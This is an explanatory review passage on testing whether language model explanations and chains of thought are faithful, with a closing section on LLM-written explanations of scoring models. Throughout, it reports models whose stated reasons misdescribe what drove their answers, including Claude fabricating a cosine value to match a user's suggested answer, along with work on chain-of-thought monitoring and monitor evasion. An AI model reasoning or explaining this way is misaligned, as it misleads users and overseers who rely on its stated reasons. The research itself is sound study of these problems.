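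Another test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, a property researchers call simulatability. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis of probable heart disease is mainly the patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the prediction test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They prefer it to the hint test partly because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. That concern may be premature, since the eleven newer models above still followed simple hints. But the prediction test also counts what an explanation reveals in its favor, whereas the hint test only checks for one known omission.

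Each model answered yes-or-no questions about people described in seven datasets, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained its answers. For each question, the researchers picked a counterfactual from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models, including some of the 18, then acted as predictors. They saw the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicted the model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

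gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. Dividing by the original error rate makes results comparable when some models are easier to predict than others. An improvement from 90% to 99% is also nine percentage points, but it removes 90% of the errors.

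Explanations helped for all 18 models, with average gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% for diabetes. A perfect score was impossible because the models don't always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while the actual explanations gave 35.6%.

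Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors as much. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that was from a different family but had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
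| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, even when the borrowed ones came from stronger models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, so an outsider who knows only the question and the answer can apparently guess most of the useful reasons. The small remaining advantage is real, but it need not come from a model inspecting its own computation. The same training may lead a model both to mention age more often and to base more of its answers on age.

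The average also obscures highly misleading explanations, meaning those that all five predictors read before predicting wrongly. These made up about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The smallest models did worst, with a rate of 15.1% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the rate was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the income prediction task, the rate rose when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding a prejudice.

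In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose for a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it followed the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The principle still called for going straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so repeated runs would help to rule out chance. Still, the stated principle can't be the whole basis for the choice if the models abandon it when the sexes are swapped, and no one could have discovered this from the first explanation alone.

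### People as predictors

The predictors in that study were language models, which may get more out of an explanation than people do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version, first without its explanation and then with it.

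The human participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. By the formula above, that is a gain of only 0.020 / 0.386 ≈ 5%, which could be due to chance or to having a second look. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. On the same kind of task, with explanations from three models, weak LLM judges improved by about 31 percentage points and strong ones by about 15. The LLM judges agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people here.

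The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. For instance, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to abandon a correct prediction and wrongly predict that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The gain also depended on how the question was changed. It was 6 points when Hong and Roth added background facts to a question, and about zero when they used variations written by language models.

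These were general-knowledge questions, and the explanations came from an older model. An applicant reading a lender's letter has a narrower task, and a letter that states the 40% limit gives the kind of criterion that helped. But the results are a reason not to assume that an explanation that helps another model will also help a person.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A developer can also ask the model, rather than an observer, to predict its behavior. In a counterfactual self-explanation, the model edits an input just enough, by its own estimate, to change its answer. The developer then gives the edited input to the model in a fresh run and checks whether the answer changes. For example, a model might call the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" positive and offer "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" as the edit that would make it negative. The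 developer can check this by running the model once on the edited review.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit texts so that their own answers would change. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other. The flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as the evidence for the answer.

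A model could get a perfect flip rate by replacing entire reviews with hostile ones, so Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text remained. Most edits were small, which makes the flips more informative.

One prompt told the model to name its key reasons first and then edit those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations, but they changed the model's answer less often. The prompt seems to have steered the models towards what people would consider important and away from what determined the models' answers. A developer who judged these explanations only by how sensible they looked would have chosen the worse prompt.

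The lender could use the same check if a language model made the recommendation. Suppose the model's explanation is that it would have approved the loan with repayments of 1,150 a month. The lender can change only the repayments in the file to 1,150 and run the model again. If the recommendation is still refusal, the explanation is wrong. If it is now approval, this change is enough for this applicant, but a smaller change or deleting the manager's note might also have been enough.

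An explanation may let people predict every answer correctly and still misdescribe how the model works. Anyone who believed Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 could predict its answers to similar sums, although the account didn't match what researchers saw inside the model. The simulatability gain can't detect this kind of error, because an observer who can add predicts every answer without the explanation, and the formula then divides zero by zero. To find out whether the written steps produced the answer, researchers have to change the steps or examine the model's internal computation.

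## Testing stated reasoning by changing it and by looking inside the model

When a model writes a chain of thought, information in its input can affect the answer through the written steps or directly. The model may read the applicant's figures, write down the repayment ratio and base its recommendation on what it wrote. But the whole file is still in its input when it answers, so the branch manager's note can change the recommendation without appearing in any step.

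### Through the written steps or around them

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) turns this picture into three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer. H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read only the chain, is low.
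- Completeness: the chain contains everything in the prompt that matters for the answer. I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the chain.
- Necessity: the model uses the chain, so changing C changes A.

A chain of thought that gives reasons for and against the application but reaches no conclusion isn't sufficient, because a reader couldn't predict the recommendation from it. If the manager's note then determines the recommendation, the chain isn't complete either. A chain that gives a clear argument for refusal is sufficient, but it isn't necessary if the model would have refused whatever it had written. The argument is then a post-rationalisation, which only an experiment that changes the chain can detect.

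Jia and colleagues estimate how much the answer depends on each of the two paths by hiding part of the input from the model when it answers. If hiding the prompt changes the answer's probabilities a lot, information was reaching the answer without passing through the chain. If hiding the chain changes them a lot, the model was using the chain. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt's tokens and in the chain's tokens.

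To check these measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. LLM judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but hiding the chain ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. This is fairly weak support for the measures that matched the judges' ranking, because a random ranking of two models would match it half the time.

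A chain of thought can also meet all three requirements and still mislead. The manager's note might lead the model to write a one-sided case against the applicant, which then leads to refusal. All the information passes through the written steps, but a reader can't tell from them that the note made them one-sided. Deleting the note, as in a hint test, would reveal its influence.

### Editing the steps

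The most direct test of necessity is to edit the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues used four edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Suppose a model's chain begins "Repayments are 1,350 / 3,000 = 45% of income", goes on to the 40% limit and the missing guarantor, and concludes that the policy rules out the loan. The edits would look like this:

| Edit | What replaces the chain | What the model does next |
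|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "Repayments are 1,350 / 3,000 = 45% of income." | Answers immediately |
| Insert a mistake | "Repayments are 1,350 / 3,000 = 35% of income." | Writes the remaining steps, then answers |
| Paraphrase | "The applicant spends 45% of income on repayments." | Writes the remaining steps, then answers |
| Use filler | A row of dots | Answers immediately |

If the model still recommends refusal after the cut, it didn't need to write the later steps. But it may have used the first step, since it can easily compare 45% with 40% without writing anything down. Cutting the chain at several points shows how early the answer stops changing.

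After the inserted mistake, a model that relies on the text should find the applicant within the limit. If it still recommends refusal, it may have based that recommendation on the file, or it may have detected the mistake. A correction in the remaining steps would show that it detected the mistake, but models sometimes correct errors without comment, as when 16 cm became 13 cm in the triangle example. If the model switches to approval, the text can clearly change its recommendation. That doesn't prove that the original text affected the recommendation, because a model that would have refused from the file alone might still follow a false calculation when given one.

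Paraphrasing tests whether the useful information lies in the meaning of the steps or in their exact wording. Replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots, tests whether their content matters at all, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers and could in principle help by itself. Lanham and colleagues found that dots brought no benefit and that paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, so the gain from a chain of thought seems to have come from what the steps meant. The other two edits rarely changed the answer on some sets of multiple-choice questions but often changed it on a set of algebra problems, and larger models tended to depend less on their written steps.

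The cutting test is unreliable for judging a single chain of thought. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five datasets that label chains as faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3, its balanced accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are themselves judgments, since nobody can observe faithfulness directly, but a test that does little better than guessing on some datasets needs other evidence to support it.

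### How much one step matters

Edits put text in front of a model that it might never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by leaving the chain as it is and rerunning the model from each point in it. After every step, they let the model finish 50 times and count how often it reaches its original answer:

importance of a step = share of reruns with the same answer after the step − share before it

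While working on a competition geometry problem, a model checked its work twice, in remarks that look much alike. It first checked whether it had set up the problem wrongly, and the share didn't change. Later it checked whether it had misplaced point A and found a sign error, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%.

With fifty reruns, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 10. Comparing neighbouring steps therefore can't reliably detect a change of 10 points, so Du and colleagues look for lasting shifts along the whole chain. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it shifts the share by more than 10 points.

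They tested small models (Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on maths problems, mostly with thinking mode off. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the proportion was even lower with thinking mode on. Chains for the hardest problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while chains for easy problems often contained none.

A hint in the prompt can remove the consequential steps from a model's reasoning. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its chains contained a consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time, and in most cases the outcome was settled before it began to write.

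A step can score zero and still be necessary, because reruns measure whether the outcome was still open, not whether the model needed the step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model always gets the parts right, it reaches the same answer from any point in the chain, so no step changes the odds of that answer. Yet a wrong value for one part could change the answer. The calculation of 45% in the loan example would score zero for the same reason.

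This affects one of the study's own conclusions. With thinking mode on, the correct answer was likely from the first step onward in 61% of responses, compared with 24% without it. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began its response. But the model wrote out its steps in every rerun, so the result shows only that it would reliably solve the problem, and it may have needed to write out the steps to do so.

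Readers may find it hard to pick out the steps that mattered. The best LLM judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of what measurement noise would have allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically to spot consequential steps. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with a wrong final answer, but only 8% to 16% were in responses with a right one. This may be partly because a small model often invents its wrong answer in the last line, which is easy to spot. Larger judges might do better, and the study didn't test people. Still, someone who summarises a correct chain of thought by its "key step" is probably guessing which step that was.

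### Reading the answer before the text states it

Researchers can also examine the activations of an open-weight model, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes and generates text. A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from these numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations partway through the chain of thought. A probe that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which tokens to give more weight.

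They compared the probe with two other methods. The first was Lanham and colleagues' test, which cuts the chain short and makes the model answer. In the second, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial chain and named the answer it pointed to, or reported that it didn't yet point to one. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are much larger than the models in Du and colleagues' work.

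On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster, on average, the probe's accuracy rose than Gemini's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a noticeable gap remained even on hard questions.

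One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. But the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

"Performative" may be too strong a word. A student who recognises the right option at once and then checks the others isn't performing. A probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the answer, not that the model has stopped considering alternatives. But the later steps usually added little. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. For an easy question, then, a long chain of thought may justify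 the answer well without being how the model reached it.

The probes also help to interpret passages where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 4.5 times in the rest. In one of the less certain chains, DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, then noted that the question was about Python 3 and corrected itself as the probe's prediction changed too. Such passages are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. However, the researchers found no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" can't be assumed to mark the point at which the model changed its answer.

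### Tracing the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace how a model computes an answer, which a probe may not reveal even when it finds the answer in the activations. They build a substitute model whose parts correspond to recognisable features, such as "a number ending in 6", and map which features influenced which others in producing an output. They then suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

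Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. In the map for this sum, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

In another trace, Claude worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. The prompt asked for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. The trace showed that it had derived the 0.8 from the user's 4, as the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. Every step after the first follows from the one before, and replacing 0.8 with another number might well have changed the answer. The chain could therefore have passed an editing test for faithfulness, even though the answer had determined the reasoning.

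Tracing takes expert work for each prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Wang and colleagues automate a cruder version. Their method estimates how a layer's activations affect the words the model is likely to produce later, and uses that estimate to translate the activations into words. They translate the activations of each layer at successive stages of the chain of thought, then compare faithful and unfaithful chains written for the same question.

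In faithful chains, the words that stood out stayed closer to the question, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful chains, words about explaining and reporting dominated early on. A simple classifier using these patterns reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.9% for Qwen3 and 73.7% for Llama 3.1, against 65.5% and 64.4% for the best alternative methods. An LLM judge that read only the text averaged about 57% for Qwen3, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier learned from labelled examples. The classifier still misjudges roughly one chain in four, which is too many to rely on it when deciding whether to trust a particular explanation.

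### Tasks that need written steps

The evidence so far suggests that models depend more on their reasoning when a task is hard. Emmons and colleagues (2025) explain why in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A chain of thought can rationalise something the model has already worked out, or it can be the computation itself. When a task is too long for the model to complete in one pass, it has to compute in writing, where a reader can follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found support for this in 2025 when it gave models hints that took several steps to use. Models that used these hints nearly always showed the work.

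The argument doesn't cover influences that are easy to process, such as the manager's note, so the same chain of thought can be reliable about a long repayment schedule and still omit the note.

Some omissions do no harm. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. The chain isn't completely faithful, but anyone who knows the times tables can follow it. They conclude that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard and perhaps impossible to measure. They ask instead whether a reader can predict a given property of the model's behaviour from its reasoning. By that standard, leaving out the manager's note is serious, because no reader could supply it.

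Models can also do more and more without written steps. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models like GPT-5.5 can, without a chain of thought, correctly answer questions that take people about three minutes about half the time, and the length of question they can handle has doubled roughly every year since 2019. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to base models that predict text better and to some changes in architecture.

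### Training for informative reasoning

Training may encourage a model to use its written steps even when it can answer without them. Jia and colleagues do this by changing how the model learns from its rewards. In one version, the model writes its response as usual, but during the update the answer has no direct access to the prompt, so training mostly strengthens the path through the chain of thought. In another, the answer keeps that access, but the update can't reinforce the direct path from prompt to answer.

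The experiments with these methods used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, models solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. In another, they repaired faulty code and could cheat by storing the expected test results in a table. The training made reliance on the guess or the table more visible in the chain of thought, and in some settings it also made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

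Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the more general aim of training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour across related inputs. If a model's explanation gives the repayment ratio as the deciding factor, changing the ratio should change the recommendation and deleting the manager's note should not. Training can fix a mismatch by teaching the model either to report that it followed the note or not to follow it. The second would be better for a lender that wants decisions based on its policy.

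Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt, the model writes several chains and outputs. The reward for a chain compares the probability of its own output given that chain with the average probability of the same output across all the chains:

reward = [log p(output | prompt, own chain) − log(average of p(output | prompt, chain))] / output length

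Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single word, "refuse". If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 after the chain that actually preceded it and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9 / 0.3) ≈ 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is zero. The method needs no labels or judge. It concentrates on the less informative chains and limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain can change, so that the model can't easily earn the reward by giving its words a private meaning.

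Anwar and colleagues first tested whether this training could repair reasoning that had become too brief. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which lowered an LLM judge's rating of their completeness and readability on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. In one setting, the new training reversed 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

They then used Du and colleagues' method to test whether the written steps had more effect on the answer. The table shows the share of chains with at least one consequential step. The GPQA-Diamond figures come from the setting that allowed larger changes to the model. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, answered the ethical questions.

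| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, ordinary model | 41.9% | 45.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, model trained to be brief | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| Ethical questions | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| Ethical questions with a hint | 24.0% | 32.0% |

All four shares rose, but the gains are uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap in every row. The chains also became longer, roughly doubling in average length on the ethical questions. A longer chain has more chances to contain a consequential step, and the proportion of consequential text fell on the ethical questions. The model trained to be brief is the most encouraging case, because both the proportion and the length rose.

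The reward also doesn't encourage the model to disclose an influence that affects every output for a prompt in the same way. It counts only what a chain reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals, and it compares chains written for the same prompt. If the manager's note makes the model refuse every time, mentioning the note doesn't help distinguish one output from another, so the model earns nothing for disclosing it.

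## Explaining another model's prediction from its numbers

A scoring model produced the score that helped to refuse the loan, and a separate language model wrote the letter. When a language model explains another model's prediction, its main source is a table of feature contributions. A program can compare much of the explanation with that table, so this kind of explanation is easier to check than one based on documents. But the table doesn't contain the reasons that readers usually want.

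The process usually has six steps:

1. The scoring model makes a prediction, such as 0.38 against a threshold of 0.50.
2. A program computes how much each feature (each input to the scoring model) contributed.
3. The program ranks the features by the size of their contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, and keeps the top three or four.
4. A prompt gives the language model the prediction, the ranked table, a description of each feature and some instructions.
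5. The language model writes the explanation.
6. A checker compares the explanation with the table.

### What a contribution means

SHAP is the most widely used method for computing contributions. It starts from a base value, usually the model's average prediction, and divides the difference between that value and the actual prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, an average over combinations of the other features. *TokenShapley* uses the same kind of average for passages.

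Leaving savings aside, suppose the loan score falls from 0.61 to 0.36 if only the repayment ratio counts, to 0.51 if only short employment counts, and to 0.34 if both do. The ratio lowers the score by 0.25 when it comes first and by 0.17 when it comes second, so its average contribution is −0.21. Employment lowers the score by 0.10 or 0.02, for an average of −0.06. While the ratio still counts, ignoring employment would raise the score by only 0.02, so the applicant can't expect to gain 0.06 from a longer employment record.

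A contribution also describes only the scoring model's behavior. The −0.06 means that this model scores an applicant lower for short employment. This doesn't show that short employment makes people miss payments, because the model may have picked up a pattern in its training data that has another cause.

### Stories and plots

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP tables into stories of at most eight sentences. When surveyed, 66 people from a general audience found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and 36 data scientists did in 77.8%. In another survey, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

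| Question | Story | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The large advantage on the first question may partly result from prompting GPT-4 to end each story with a summary.

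A smaller pilot also favoured prose. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, showed 20 people bar charts and the best-rated of their generated explanations. Twelve preferred the prose and four preferred the charts.

Neither result shows that the explanations were accurate. In a sample story that Martens and colleagues print, a loan applicant lives in "their own house", but the table lists the housing as rented.

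### Four errors in one letter

Suppose the language model explains the loan score like this:

> Your short employment was the main reason for your low score, because people who often change jobs tend to miss payments. Your repayments, which take up 54% of your income, were the second reason. Your savings also lowered your score.

| Error | In the letter | In the lender's data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Short employment is the main reason. | Repayment ratio −0.21, employment −0.06 |
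| Wrong sign | Savings counted against the applicant. | Savings +0.04 |
| Wrong value | Repayments take up 54% of income. | 45% |
| Invented reason | People who change jobs often miss payments. | No reason given |

An applicant who believed this letter might wait a year to build up an employment record instead of paying off debt.

### Checking order, signs and values

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated the check for errors of order, sign and value. A second language model reads the explanation without seeing the contributions. For each feature, it records the position in the order of importance, whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction, and any value given. A program then compares these records with the table:

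accuracy = records that match the table / records extracted

The program calculates this separately for order, signs and values. The faulty letter scores 1/3 for order, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place. It scores 2/3 for signs and 0/1 for values. Leaving out a value doesn't lower the score, so a developer also has to check that the explanation is complete.

To test the check, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the contributions in 60 tables before a model wrote from them, and the check flagged all 60 explanations. It also flagged 8 of 60 explanations written by people, 7 of which did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording. The shuffled tables were a fairly easy test, since shuffling usually causes several errors and the check only had to catch one. But a later study, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), used a different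 extraction model and found that 94 of 100 extractions were fully correct.

Fixed rules are a poor substitute for the second language model. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same short, freely worded explanations. Sign agreement with the table was 7.5% when a program searched for set phrases and 99.9% when a language model read the explanations.

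### Signs that look wrong

The four models that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested got at least 96% of signs right with ordinary tables, about as many as human writers. The researchers then reversed each table's order and flipped every sign, so that a table might show goals lowering a football team's chance of a man-of-the-match award. Depending on the model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the resulting explanations matched the original table instead of the altered one, apparently because the models "corrected" implausible contributions.

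Real tables also contain surprising signs. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five models explain 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, using the three largest contributions. The next table shows the accuracy on German Credit, a set of loan applications from the 1970s.

| Model | Order | Signs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
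| Mistral Large | 72.3% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.0% | 60.5% | 96.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 70.3% | 67.8% | 91.7% |

On this dataset, 43% of the sign errors involved three entries that sound bad but helped the applicant: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. In 86% of the sign errors across all four datasets, the explanation presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision, as the faulty loan letter does with savings.

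Models also invent faults when the table lists none. In a third of the cases about school students, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the decision was still unfavourable because the study had set the threshold at a 10% risk of failing. Two Mistral models described some of these strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Developers could probably prevent some of these errors by including the largest contributions that counted against the person, even if they rank below the top three.

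### Reasons that are not in the table

Invented reasons are harder to check because the table contains nothing to compare them with. Prompts often ask for them, too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their models to suggest why each feature could have had its effect, and then tried to detect bad suggestions by their perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a language model assigns to the N tokens of a sentence. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Unlikely sentences therefore have higher perplexity. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

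Perplexity rose for 42 of the 47 suggestions that the researchers rewrote to be unreasonable, so the perplexity check worked there. It failed on the explanations written from reversed tables, where perplexity rose for some models and fell for others. The models had probably found sensible-sounding reasons for the false signs.

Even a perfect test of whether a reason is sensible wouldn't show that it explains the scoring model's prediction. "People who change jobs often tend to miss payments" may be true of borrowers, but the letter also implies that this is why the model deducted 0.06. That claim needs evidence about the model and its training data. Five of the data scientists Martens and colleagues surveyed raised a similar concern about the stories' assumptions, and one called it "postulating beyond the facts". A letter is safest if it leaves such reasons out or labels them as background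 that doesn't come from the scoring model.

### Grading, revising and merging drafts

An LLM judge can grade the explanation directly instead of extracting its claims. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write explanations and to grade them for accuracy, completeness and style. On accuracy, the grader agreed with human labels for 48 of 50 explanations. The researchers had adjusted the grader's prompt using the same 50, so it may do worse on new ones.

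Without examples in the prompt, the writer scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 0.85 for conciseness. One hand-written example raised conciseness to 3.75 and lowered accuracy to 3.29. Adding three generated examples that the grader had approved raised accuracy to 3.80.

Grading errors probably caused some of the lost accuracy. Explanations that described a file as "larger" scored zero on one dataset, perhaps because the grader had no average file size for comparison. The grader also rejected a correct statement that a lack of odour and broad gills made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the grader was cautious about a dangerous subject. It may also have rejected positive or negative signs that conflicted with its prior knowledge of mushrooms, as the writers in the other studies did. Extracting the signs and comparing them with a program avoids that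 problem.

A model can also use the results of a check to revise its draft. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this with five models on five datasets. After each draft, an evaluator lists the features with an error and the type of error, and the writer tries again. In the best case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the number of explanations with errors by 90% after three rounds, using the basic design without detailed advice on how to fix each error. Revision is worth using because it is easy to automate, but it can't remove errors that the evaluator misses, and this evaluator doesn't check for invented reasons.

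The evidence for merging several drafts is weaker. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) explained counterfactuals, such as a higher income that would have led to a loan, rather than contributions. A small model writes three drafts and a second model merges them. On a dataset about income, a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters reported every changed feature correctly in 48.5% of cases. This rose to 98.0% when a trained 3-billion-parameter model merged the smaller model's drafts. But the larger model scored 98.8% when it wrote a single explanation, so most of the gain seems to come from using a better model. On data about Titanic passengers, however, merging raised the larger model's score from 62.5% to 73.7%. The scores come from a structured list that the model writes along with its explanation,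 so they don't show whether the prose was correct.

### Writing for different readers

Musicco and colleagues built a system that explains the same prediction of diabetes or stroke to a patient, a clinician or a data scientist. One model plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third reviews it and can return it for revision up to twice. In one case, the third model flagged a draft written for a patient because it listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the predicted risk.

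The explanations for clinicians and data scientists matched the table on every sign and about 99% of the order. For patients, agreement was only 69.8% for signs and 78.9% for order. The difference in order is partly deliberate, because the system moves features that patients can change, such as body mass index, ahead of features they can't, such as age. This is acceptable if the explanation doesn't present the first feature as the most important or imply that changing it would improve the patient's health, since a feature's contribution to the prediction isn't evidence of that.

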